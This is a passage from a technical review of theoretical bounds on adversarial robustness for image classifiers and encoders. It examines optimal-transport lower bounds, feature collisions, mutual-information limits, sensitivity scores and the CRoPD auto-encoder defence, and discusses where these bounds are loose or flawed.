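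Having labels for attacked data also makes $c$ measurable. Ordinary domain adaptation lacks target labels, which is why Johansson and colleagues call the corresponding term unobservable. But an attacked image keeps the label of its original, as *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* points out, so we can estimate an upper limit on $c$ by adding any head's errors on clean and attacked test images.

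But anyone who can do this can also measure the attacked error directly, and the theorem can't improve on that. AFD's own head had error rates of 0.141 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.627 under AutoAttack, so $c$ is at most their sum, 0.768. With that value, even a divergence of 0 gives a bound of 0.141 + 0.768 = 0.909, which is above the measured 0.627. A better head might lower the limit on $c$, but a valid bound can't fall below the true error. For attacks that nobody has run, both $c$ and the divergence are unknown.

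### What a reconstruction loss repairs

A reconstruction loss trains a decoder to rebuild the input from its features, which discourages the encoder from mapping different inputs to the same features. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, $\eta$ is larger for encoders that are further from invertible, and they suggest that this justifies using a reconstruction loss.

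Whether a reconstruction loss helps prevent the swap depends on which inputs the decoder has to rebuild. In the two-coordinate example, the harmful encoder keeps only the second coordinate, multiplied by 100. On clean data the first coordinate always equals this feature, so a decoder can rebuild every clean input perfectly, and a loss on clean data alone does not penalize this encoder. A loss that also covers attacked inputs does penalize it, because the clean input (1, 0.01) and the attacked input (−1, 0.01) both have the feature 1, and no decoder can rebuild both from it.

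Even then, the encoder can keep the missing information at a tiny scale. Suppose it outputs the second coordinate times 100 and the first divided by 1,000. This encoder is invertible, so $\eta$ is 0 and a decoder can rebuild every input. Clean images of class B have the features (1, 0.001), and attacked images of class A have (1, −0.001). The Wasserstein distance between all clean and all attacked features is only 0.002, and a head that relies on the first feature is right about every clean image and wrong about every attacked one. (The latent Wasserstein bound remains valid because it allows only transport between images with the same label, and under that restriction the distance is 2.)

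Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that the classifier behind it is robust. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*, prove this with an encoder and decoder that leave every input unchanged. The data sit at a few well-separated points. The classifier is confidently right at those points and confidently wrong everywhere else within the attacker's reach. An attack of length $\varepsilon$ changes the reconstruction by only $\varepsilon$, but the classification loss can be arbitrarily large.

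### Aggregate distance and paired displacement

An appendix to the same paper spells out why the Wasserstein distance can't exceed the average paired displacement. Take $n$ images with clean features $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and attacked features $z'_1,\dots,z'_n$. With equal weights, a cheapest transport plan matches the two sets one to one, so the Wasserstein distance is a minimum over all matchings $\sigma$:

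$$W_1=\min_\sigma\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|z'_i-z_{\sigma(i)}\|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|z'_i-z_i\|.$$

The right-hand side is the distance when each attacked image is paired with its own original. In the swap, the distance is zero when attacked A images are paired with clean B images and attacked B images with clean A images.

The inequality therefore doesn't justify replacing paired displacement with aggregate distance in an upper bound on the loss. Liu and colleagues' main theorem relies on paired displacement, and they state that its proof doesn't use the aggregate comparison. If the theorem used aggregate distance instead, it would imply that the swap leaves the loss unchanged.

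The two quantities are equal if every feature moves by the same vector, because no rematching then reduces the distance. They are also equal if each feature moves by less than half the distance to the nearest other clean feature in the sample, because each attacked feature is then closest to its own original. Rematching starts to reduce the distance when an attack moves features about as far as the features of different images are from each other, and attacks that make one class look like another are likely to do that.

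The inequality also requires the clean and attacked features to come from the same images. If they come from different sets of images, the measured Wasserstein distance can exceed the paired displacement. For example, with no attack the paired displacement is 0, but the features of two different samples of clean images are still some distance apart.

The distinction affects how to read the evidence for DIAL. To support their claim that an image's features barely change under attack, Levi and colleagues show a chart of five randomly chosen features. According to its caption, the chart compares each feature's mean and standard deviation over clean images with those over attacked images, and the differences are close to 0 for DIAL. They would be exactly 0 in the swap, where the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 both before and after the attack. But the paper's main text describes the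 chart as based on differences between each image and its attacked version. If so, it does measure paired displacement, though only for five features.

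## What does a representation rule out for every classifier built on it?

An upper bound on adversarial error limits how badly one network can do, while a lower bound limits how well any classifier can do and can come from the data alone. For example, if an attacker can turn an image of a 3 and an image of a 7 into the same picture, any classifier must give that picture a single label, so it gets at least one of the two images wrong under attack.

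Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes, A and B. Take an input $x$ from A and an input $x'$ from B. Let the cost $c(x,x')$ be 0 if the attacker can make the two identical and 1 otherwise. An attacker who can move each input by a distance $\varepsilon$ can do this exactly when they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, because both can then move to the midpoint. Let $C$ be the lowest average cost of any transport plan between the two classes. The lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach is then

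$$\min_f R_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

A large $C$ is good here because $C$ compares the two classes with each other, whereas the earlier bounds compared clean data with attacked data. When $\varepsilon=0$, only identical inputs have cost 0, and $C$ is the total variation distance between the classes.

One half of the proof is short. For a given classifier, let $a(x)$ be 1 if it labels $x$ correctly under every permitted attack, and 0 otherwise. If the attacker can make $x$ and $x'$ identical, at most one of $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ is 1, so for every pair

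$$a(x)+a(x')\le 1+c(x,x').$$

Averaging this over the optimal transport plan shows that the classifier's accuracies under attack on A and on B add up to at most $1+C$. Each class is half the data, so the overall accuracy is at most $(1+C)/2$ and the error at least $(1-C)/2$. The other half of the proof uses optimal transport duality to show that some classifier reaches this limit.

Suppose four points on a line are equally likely, with class A at 0 and 3, class B at 1 and 6, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The attacker can move 0 and 1 to the same point, 0.5, but can't do this for any other pair from different classes. The lowest-cost plan pairs 0 with 1 at cost 0 and 3 with 6 at cost 1, so $C=\tfrac12$ and the minimum error under attack is $\tfrac14$. A classifier achieves this minimum if it predicts B from 0.5 to 2 and above 4.5, and A elsewhere. It makes no mistakes on clean data and misclassifies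 only the point at 0 under attack.

For a sample with equally many images per class, calculating the minimum is a matching problem. It involves pairing off as many conflicting images as possible, using each image at most once, and dividing the number of pairs by the number of images. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also derives limits from optimal transport and computes the best attack by matching. It contrasts these limits with earlier results that deduce vulnerability from a classifier's errors on clean data. The four points show that the minimum can be positive even when a classifier makes no errors on clean data.

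### How far trained networks are from the limit

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal computed the minimum error for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images per class and Euclidean budgets. Adversarially trained networks had higher error than this minimum, and training did not converge above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart, since raising their minimum error to one half takes a much larger budget. Overlap between the classes therefore doesn't explain why training fails at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10.

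The choice of training loss may explain part of the gap. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, compute the corresponding limit for cross-entropy. In the four-point example, a network does best at 0.5 by giving each class a probability of one half, so the minimum average loss is $(2\log2)/4\approx0.35$. They found that trained networks came closer to the minimum loss than to the minimum error.

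*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the limit to more than two classes, where it also matters whether the attacker can make three images identical. Suppose three images from different classes are equally likely. If the attacker can make any two identical but not all three, a classifier that picks at random between the two candidates is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, no classifier is right more than a third of the time on average. At small budgets, conflicts among three or more images have little effect on the limit. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 3, adding 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way conflicts left the computed limit unchanged.

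For planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES had an error of about 0.6 at a budget where the minimum was near 0. On all ten classes, the best certified network on a public leaderboard had an error of 0.6 at a budget of 1, where the minimum was 0. (The network's true error may be lower, since certificates can miss safe inputs.)

A minimum near 0 means that almost no training images from different classes lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. If none do, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training image gets the whole training set right under attack. It may still do badly on other images, so a minimum near 0 doesn't mean that a robust classifier for new images exists. The minimum for a sample is, on average, no higher than the minimum for the population, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in that sample. These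 experiments therefore show that robust training fits its training data poorly, but they don't show how robust a network could be on test data.

### Feature collisions

Suppose the encoder is fixed but the head can be any function. In the four-point example, let $g(x)=\min(x,3)$, which maps 6 to 3 and leaves 0, 1 and 3 unchanged. No head can tell the inputs 3 and 6 apart, so every head gets one of them wrong. Under attack, it also gets 0 or 1 wrong. The minimum error therefore rises from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac12$, which a head that always answers A achieves.

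An encoder can force the same error under attack without merging any clean points. Suppose it is flat between 3.5 and 5.5 and has slope 1 everywhere else. The inputs 3 and 6 now have the features 3 and 4, and some head classifies all four clean points correctly. But the attacker can move 3 to 3.5 and 6 to 5.5, which have the same feature, so the minimum error under attack is again $\tfrac12$. The encoder's Lipschitz constant is 1, so a small Lipschitz constant doesn't prevent collisions.

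Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, develop this idea for neural networks with two classes. For inputs $u$ and $v$, they define the smallest budget that produces a collision:

$$\varepsilon_g(u,v)=\min_{\tilde u,\tilde v\,:\,g(\tilde u)=g(\tilde v)}\max\big(\|\tilde u-u\|,\|\tilde v-v\|\big).$$

Without an encoder, $\varepsilon_g(u,v)$ is half the distance between $u$ and $v$. The flat stretch in the example reduces it from 1.5 to 0.5 for the points 3 and 6. Two inputs from different classes conflict if $\varepsilon_g(u,v)\le\varepsilon$, and the minimum error follows from the conflicts as before.

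The clean features alone don't determine this budget. Suppose an encoder outputs only the direction of a point from the origin, so that (1, 0) and (100, 0) have the same feature. An attacker who can move a point by up to 2 can turn the first point in any direction but the second by only about one degree.

For a linear layer and Euclidean budgets, the budget needed is exactly half the length of the part of $v-u$ that the layer doesn't discard. If $u=(0,0)$, $v=(6,8)$ and the layer keeps only the first coordinate, a budget of 3 is enough, compared with 5 for the raw inputs.

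ReLUs make the problem harder because the information they discard depends on which units are on. For example, a pair of ReLUs replaces negative coordinates with 0. The points (1, 4) and (9, −5) are about 12.04 apart, so an attacker must be able to move each point by 6.02 to make them identical. Making their features identical requires moving each point by only 5. The attacker moves them to (4, 0) and (4, −5), and the ReLUs map both to (4, 0).

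For each on–off pattern of the units, finding the collision that needs the smallest budget is a convex problem. Bhagoji and colleagues start with the pattern at the midpoint of the two inputs, solve that problem, and move to a neighbouring pattern whenever this could lower the budget. The search may end before it finds the smallest budget overall, but the lower bound on error is still valid because every collision found is real and missing one only makes the bound smaller.

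They applied the method to small networks trained on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In a fully connected network, the first linear layer raised the minimum loss, the first ReLU layer raised it considerably more, and the second linear layer added little. The minimum loss was lower for adversarially trained encoders than for ordinary ones, although training with a larger budget sometimes raised it at a given layer. It was higher for narrower networks. A linear convolutional layer had no effect because it produced more features than there were pixels, so it didn't have to discard anything.

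The limit counts only exact collisions, so it can make an encoder look better than it is in practice. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of replacing them with 0, so it adds no collisions. Even with a factor of one millionth, the limit is the same as for raw inputs, but a head would have to magnify tiny differences enormously to reach it.

Near-collisions may therefore matter more in practice, and they occur in transformers, whose attention layers the collision search can't handle. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports images with very different content but almost identical features, and images that look the same but have very different features. ImageBind, a model that processes images and other media, put images with similar features in the same class whatever they showed. A head with a limited slope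 can't separate such images much better, although the collision bound doesn't rule out that an arbitrary head could.

### How much information survives an attack

Zhu and colleagues derive a limit from mutual information, which also works for more than two classes. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between an input $X$ and its features $Z=g(X)$ is the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the input. Features that reveal which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to, and nothing else, carry $\log10\approx2.30$ units. The representation vulnerability of an encoder is the most information that an attack can remove:

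$$\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)=\sup_{X'}\big[I(X;g(X))-I(X';g(X'))\big],$$

where the distribution of $X'$ may be any within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean one. If there are $K$ equally common classes, every head $h$ satisfies

$$R_\varepsilon(h\circ g)\ge1-\frac{I(X;Z)-\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)+\log2}{\log K}.$$

The difference $I(X;Z)-\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)$ is the information the features still carry about the input after the worst attack. The attacked features can't carry more information about the label than about the attacked input, so when this difference is small enough, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate under attack for every classifier built on them.

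The $\log2$ in the numerator makes the bound weak when there are few classes. With two classes, the right-hand side is never positive. With ten classes and features that carry no information, the bound gives a minimum error of 0.70, although no head can do better than the 0.90 error of guessing.

Zhu and colleagues estimated these quantities for the class scores of CIFAR-10 networks under attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255. In ordinary networks, almost no information was left after an attack, so the bound allowed about 30 percent accuracy, while measured accuracy was close to zero. For adversarially trained networks, the bound allowed about 75 percent, while accuracy under PGD was about 50 percent. The best of them, a DenseNet121, kept 1.08 units of information, so its limit was $(1.08+0.69)/2.30$, or 77.0 percent.

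These figures aren't proved limits, because a neural network estimates the mutual information and can miss much of it. When an encoder adds no noise, the true value is the entropy of the features. For 10,000 equally likely images with different features, that is $\log10{,}000\approx9.2$, whereas the highest clean estimate was about 1.75. If the estimate after an attack is also too low, the true limit on accuracy is higher than 77 percent. The search can also miss the worst attack, which would make the estimated limit too high. The estimates are still useful for comparing networks, because those that lost less information tended to lose less accuracy under attack.

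Training experiments give more direct evidence that the encoder matters. Zhu and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 encoders without labels, one to maximize clean mutual information and the other to maximize the mutual information left after an attack. They then fixed each encoder and adversarially trained a two-layer head on it. Accuracy under PGD was 15.1 percent with the first encoder and 31.5 percent with the second, compared with 40.5 percent when they adversarially trained the whole network with labels. Clean accuracy was also higher with the second encoder, at 52.3 percent compared with 29.8 percent.

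### The codes behind generated images

"Latent space" has a second meaning. A generative model produces an image from a list of random numbers, called a code, and researchers also call the space of codes a latent space. The generator $G$ runs in the opposite direction to an encoder, from codes to images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that all images come from such a generator, with codes $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. They define three radii for an image $G(z)$:

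- The code radius is the length of the shortest change to $z$ that changes the predicted label.
- The in-distribution radius $r_{\text{in}}$ is the distance in pixels to the nearest image with a different predicted label that the generator can produce.
- The unconstrained radius is the distance in pixels to the nearest image of any kind with a different predicted label.

The unconstrained radius can't exceed the in-distribution radius, because it allows more images.

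To bound the code radius, suppose a classifier divides the codes into two regions, each with probability one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the codes within distance $t$ of one region, including the region itself, have total probability at least $\Phi(t)$, with equality when the boundary is flat. At least $\Phi(t)-\tfrac12$ of the codes therefore lie in the other region but within $t$ of the boundary. The same holds with the regions swapped, so at least $2\Phi(t)-1$ of all codes lie within $t$ of the boundary, which is 95 percent for $t=2$. A typical code has length about $\sqrt d$, or 10 when $d=100$, so in that case changing a code by a fifth of its length can nearly always change the label.

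This argument needs no assumption about the generator. Turning it into a statement about pixels does, because a small change to the code could produce a completely different image. If $G$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and no class contains more than half the images, then

$$\Pr\big[r_{\text{in}}\le\eta\big]\ge1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

With $\eta=2L$, at least 83 percent of images have an in-distribution radius of $2L$ or less. (The full theorem replaces $\eta/L$ with a more general measure of smoothness.) If $L$ is small and $d$ is large, $2L$ is small compared with the length of a typical image, so every classifier has small adversarial perturbations.

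The theorem covers any change in the prediction, including one that is correct because the image now shows something else, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, a smooth generator with a high-dimensional code can't describe natural images.

They also show that any classifier $f$ can be modified so that allowing unrealistic images at most halves the distance an attacker must move a generated image to change its label. The modified classifier finds the generated image nearest to its input and returns the label $f$ gives that image. If an attacker moves a generated image $x$ by a distance $s$, the nearest generated image to the result is at most $s$ from it, and so at most $2s$ from $x$. Changing the label therefore requires $s$ to be at least half of $f$'s in-distribution radius. The drawback is that the modified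 classifier has to search the whole range of the generator.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the limits with real classifiers, using a generator with 100-dimensional codes. The least robust quarter of images have radii no larger than the figures below, which are percentages of the average length of a code or image. The last column gives the figure for the most robust of three networks in each row.

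| Dataset and radius | Theoretical limit | Highest measured |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, code | 1.6 | 0.66 |
| SVHN, in-distribution | 36 | 3.3 |
| SVHN, unconstrained | 36 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, code | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, in-distribution | 10 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, unconstrained | 10 | 0.20 |

The measured code radii are within a factor of about 2 to 5 of their limit, while the pixel radii are 11 to 50 times smaller than their own limit. Fawzi and colleagues attribute part of this difference to their smoothness estimate, which can be far too conservative.

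Another weakness is that a single code space forces codes for different classes to lie next to each other, whereas real images of cats and trucks may form separate sets. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, use a separate generator for each class. With one generator for all of MNIST, they estimated a Lipschitz constant of 27, and the earlier theorem gave no useful limit for Euclidean budgets below 3. The constants for single digits were much smaller, such as 7.9 for the digit 0.

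With separate generators, a perfect classifier need not have any small adversarial perturbations, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the classifier already makes some mistakes. If it misclassifies a share $\alpha$ of each class, the same inequality shows how fast the set of vulnerable codes grows around those mistakes. Apart from a small correction, accuracy under attack is at most

$$1-\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\Big).$$

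With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=L$, this is about 74 percent.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on generated images, so the assumption about the data held exactly. For ten ImageNet classes and a budget of 2, the theoretical limit was 81.8 percent, but the best network reached only 49.1 percent under PGD. At a budget of 3, the figures were 80.0 and 27.8 percent. The true gap may be wider, because they estimated $L$ by sampling, which tends to make both $L$ and the limit too low, and because PGD can miss successful attacks.

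A wide gap could mean that the networks are poor or that the limit is too high. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues searched for adversarial examples among images that the generators could produce. The networks withstood these attacks much more often than ordinary attacks, and on the ImageNet classes their accuracy came closer to the limit. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the best possible accuracy is the same under both kinds of attack, because one can always correct a classifier's answers on images that the generators can't produce. If the search found most of the successful attacks, the networks are weak mainly on those images, and much more robust classifiers are possible for this data.

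## How much does the movement of each input's features say about the loss?

When the head is a single linear layer, the distance an attack can move an image's features limits how much it can raise the loss on that image. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) formalize this limit in two theorems in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. The theorems apply to transfer learning, in which someone takes an encoder trained on one dataset and fits a new head for another task.

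Let $W_i$ be the head's weights for class $i$, so that the score of class $i$ is $W_i\cdot g(x)$. An attack $\delta$ changes this score by $W_i\cdot(g(x+\delta)-g(x))$, which is at most $\|W_i\|$ times the paired displacement. If no score changes by more than $t$, the cross-entropy loss rises by at most $2t$, because the worst an attacker can do is lower the true class's score by $t$ and raise all the others by $t$. Taking the worst attack on each of $n$ images and averaging gives

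$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x_i+\delta),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\Big]\;\le\;2\max_j\|W_j\|\;\cdot\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|.$$

The average on the right is the adversarial sensitivity (AS) score. The attack that moves the features furthest may differ from the one that raises the loss most, but this difference can only make the right-hand side larger. Other losses need a different constant and sometimes a different norm of the weights.

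To cover the whole population, the theorem adds $B\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$ to the right-hand side, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. The bound then holds with probability $1-\rho$. With $n = 10{,}000$ images, a loss of at most 10 and 95 percent confidence, the extra term is about 0.14. The images must be independent of the network, so its training images can't be used.

The score needs no labels, so anyone can compute it before choosing a task. It also registers movements that an aggregate distance can miss. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a weak single-step attack on an ordinary network moved features by about a tenth of the median distance between two clean images. A test based on the MMD gave an average p-value of 0.12, above the usual 0.05 threshold for detection.

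### How loose the bound is

Nern and colleagues froze two adversarially trained encoders, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, and fitted linear heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image, which contains photographs of six kinds of scene. For each task they ran 20-step PGD twice, once to raise the loss and once to move the features as far as possible. The budget per pixel was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

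The table shows the rise in loss divided by $2\max_j\|W_j\|$, so by the theorem, the first column cannot exceed the second. The last three columns are percentages of test images, and the final one relates to the single-image theorem derived below.

| Encoder and task | Scaled rise in loss | AS score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Margin condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 |
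| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 84 | 56.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 92 | 16 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 |

The bound is between 12 and 55 times larger than the rise that PGD found. In the first row, the attack raised the loss from 0.82 to 1.55, while the theorem allows a rise of 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so the bound doesn't rule out the attacked network doing worse than guessing.

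Part of the slack comes from assuming that the features move exactly along one of the head's weight vectors. In a space of 100 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has a tenth of its length along any given vector. A score that has to hold for every task will also be too high for most of them. Nern and colleagues tested an encoder for drawings of simple shapes on four tasks, such as estimating a shape's size or position. The AS score was 2.29 for all four, while the scaled rise in error ranged from 0.02 to 0.10.

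The theorem suggests keeping the head's weights small. Adding a penalty on them lowered the largest $\|W_j\|$ in the first row from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. The smaller rise is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because halving every weight halves every score and can shrink the rise in loss without changing any prediction, with or without an attack.

### What the score predicts

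A loose bound could still rank tasks correctly, and for large differences this one does. The ImageNet encoder had a score of 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, and accuracy under attack on the three new tasks fell in that order. Nern and colleagues suggest computing the score on the new images first, and not expecting robustness to carry over if it is much higher than on the encoder's own training data. (Comparing scores between encoders would be a mistake, because rescaling the features changes the score.)

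Smaller differences in the score are less informative about the loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-100 encoder's score is twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet the attack lowers accuracy by about 28 points on both. The ImageNet encoder received CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 256 pixels across. Enlarging them to only 128 lowered the score from 15.7 to 12.7, a fairly small change, but raised accuracy under attack from 16 to 57 percent.

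Nern and colleagues also found no relation between an encoder's AS score before fine-tuning and its robustness afterwards. Fine-tuning all the weights of the CIFAR-100 encoder on clean CIFAR-10 images raised clean accuracy from 70.9 to 94.2 percent but cut accuracy under attack from 42.2 to 3.9 percent, while the AS score rose from 0.98 to 8.93. The same procedure raised the ImageNet encoder's accuracy under attack from 15.8 to 38.4 percent.

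Feature movement seems to be a better predictor when no attacker chooses its direction. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression and blurring, to images for six widely used encoders. Average accuracy on the edited images was roughly a linear function of how far the features had spread. An attack on the classifier is designed to push features towards the nearest decision boundary, which ordinary edits have no tendency to do.

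### A condition for one image

The other theorem concerns a single image, and the head's weights enter through differences between classes. Suppose the network predicts class $y$. Its lead over class $j$ after an attack is

$$f_y(x+\delta)-f_j(x+\delta)=f_y(x)-f_j(x)+(W_y-W_j)\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big),$$

and the last term can't be lower than $-\|W_y-W_j\|$ times the displacement. The prediction is therefore safe if

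$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|<\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|}.$$

The right-hand side is the normalized margin. If the closest rival class scores 0.7 below the winner and their weights differ by a vector of length 2, the margin is 0.35. An attack that moves the features by at most 0.3 then leaves a lead of at least 0.1. Multiplying all features by ten and adjusting the head to match multiplies both sides by ten, so this condition doesn't have the AS score's problem with units.

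For a linear head, the normalized margin is exactly the distance from $g(x)$ to the nearest point in feature space with a different prediction. All the slack in the condition therefore comes from the encoder, since an attacker may be able to move the features far, but not towards that point. The slack is large. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, the condition held for 13.4 percent of images, while 42.2 percent withstood the attack. On Intel Image with the ImageNet encoder, the best case, the figures were 56.2 and 85.3 percent.

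Every image that met the condition also withstood PGD. Nern and colleagues also argue that most of these images would withstand twice the budget, because accuracy at twice the budget (18.4 percent in that run on CIFAR-10) was higher than the share of images that met the condition (11.3 percent). But these totals don't show that the same images are in both groups.

The condition isn't yet a certificate, because PGD searches for the largest displacement and can miss it. If the search finds a movement of 0.3 and the margin is 0.35, the condition appears to hold, but the theorem gives no guarantee if another permitted change moves the features by 0.4. Nern and colleagues chose the PGD settings that gave the highest scores, which makes a large miss less likely but doesn't rule one out. The perfect agreement with the second attack doesn't rule one out either, since both searches follow gradients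 through the same encoder and could fail for the same reason. A certificate needs an upper limit on the displacement, for example from a proved Lipschitz constant for the encoder.

### From displacement to contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels by making the features of two versions of an image similar and those of different images dissimilar. In adversarial contrastive learning, one of the two versions is an attacked copy. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the loss from this training to bound the damage attacks can do on a later task.

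Let $z$ and $z'$ be the features of an image and its attacked copy, both of length 1. Write $s_0$ for their cosine similarity and $s_1,\dots,s_M$ for the similarities between $z$ and the features of $M$ other images. With a constant $\tau$ called the temperature, the loss in the proof is

$$L_{\text{con}}=\mathbb E\Big[-\frac{s_0}{\tau}+\log\sum_{k=0}^{M}e^{s_k/\tau}\Big].$$

If $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the later task's loss as a function of the features, the theorem states that

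$$\text{adversarial loss}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\;K\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(M+1)-L_{\text{con}}\big)}.$$

The proof starts like that of Nern and colleagues, by limiting the rise in loss to $K$ times the average displacement. For vectors of length 1, $\|z'-z\|^2=2-2s_0$, and the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so the average displacement is at most $\sqrt{2-2\,\mathbb E[s_0]}$. By the definition of $L_{\text{con}}$, $\mathbb E[s_0]$ equals $\tau$ times the difference between the average log-sum and $L_{\text{con}}$. The proof then replaces the average log-sum with $\ln(M+1)$, based on the claim that $\ln(M+1)$ is never larger than the average log-sum.

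The formula does not always give a real number. With $\tau=0.5$ and $M=255$, $\ln(M+1)$ is 5.545 and the expression under the root is $L_{\text{con}}-3.545$. A contrastive loss of 3.8 gives a bound of about $0.5K$, but a loss of 3 gives the square root of −0.545.

The replacement step rules out such losses. If the average log-sum is at least 5.545, then $L_{\text{con}}$ is at least 5.545 − 2 = 3.545, because $s_0/\tau$ can't exceed 2. Liu and colleagues call the step a standard bound, but it can fail for a single image. If the image's similarity to its attacked copy is 1 and its similarity to every other image is −0.1, its log-sum is 5.38, which is below 5.545.

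The step is easier to justify on average. The log-sum is at least $\ln(M+1)$ plus the mean of the $s_k/\tau$, and the expected similarity between two independently drawn clean images is $\|\mathbb E[z]\|^2$, which can't be negative. The step therefore holds on average if the other images are independent clean draws and attacked copies keep a non-negative average similarity to their originals. Liu and colleagues also compare each image with attacked copies of the others, which requires a separate assumption about those similarities.

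The definition in the paper's main text causes a further problem because it leaves $s_0$ out of the sum. If an encoder's features don't move at all under attack, and the features of all other images are at right angles to $z$, the loss by that definition is $-2+\ln255=3.541$. This is just below the threshold, so the formula fails for an ideal encoder. The formula is valid only with the definition in the proof.

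Even then, the contrastive loss is an indirect measure of displacement. An encoder that gives every image the same features has no displacement, but its contrastive loss is 5.545 and the bound is $\sqrt2K$. Stopping one step earlier, at the average similarity $\mathbb E[s_0]$, gives a tighter bound that is easier to measure. But the contrastive loss discourages collapse to identical features, so it is sensible to minimize in training.

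### An auto-encoder in front of a frozen model

Liu and colleagues build a defence called CRoPD on this theorem. It leaves a large pretrained image model unchanged and puts a small auto-encoder in front of it, so the model receives a reconstructed image. The auto-encoder learns to reconstruct clean images while keeping the adversarial contrastive loss low. A linear head on top of the pretrained model then trains on clean images passed through both.

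The theorem applies to this system only loosely. $K$ has to cover everything after the encoder, including the decoder and the pretrained transformer, but the paper's formula for $K$ combines only the slopes of the decoder and the logarithm and omits the transformer's. In addition, the contrastive loss acts on a 128-number summary of the features, while the decoder receives the full features. A movement that the summary discards can therefore change the reconstruction without raising the contrastive loss.

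In the table, attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Dataset and system | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no auto-encoder | 91.6 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CRoPD | 79.3 | 40.3 | 66.1 |
| ImageNette, no auto-encoder | 96.9 | 21.6 | 1.7 |
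| ImageNette, CRoPD | 83.8 | 54.8 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-100, no auto-encoder | 81.1 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-100, CRoPD | 80.1 | 56.6 | 18.3 |

On CIFAR-10, CRoPD scores 26 points higher under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, even though AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD and should be the harder test. AutoAttack evidently failed to find many perturbations that plain PGD found. The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-10 without the auto-encoder, so the problem may be how the attack was run. In each row, robust accuracy is at most the lower of the two figures. PGD hadn't converged, since going from 10 to 20 steps lowered CRoPD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.0 to 40.3 percent, and more steps might lower it further.

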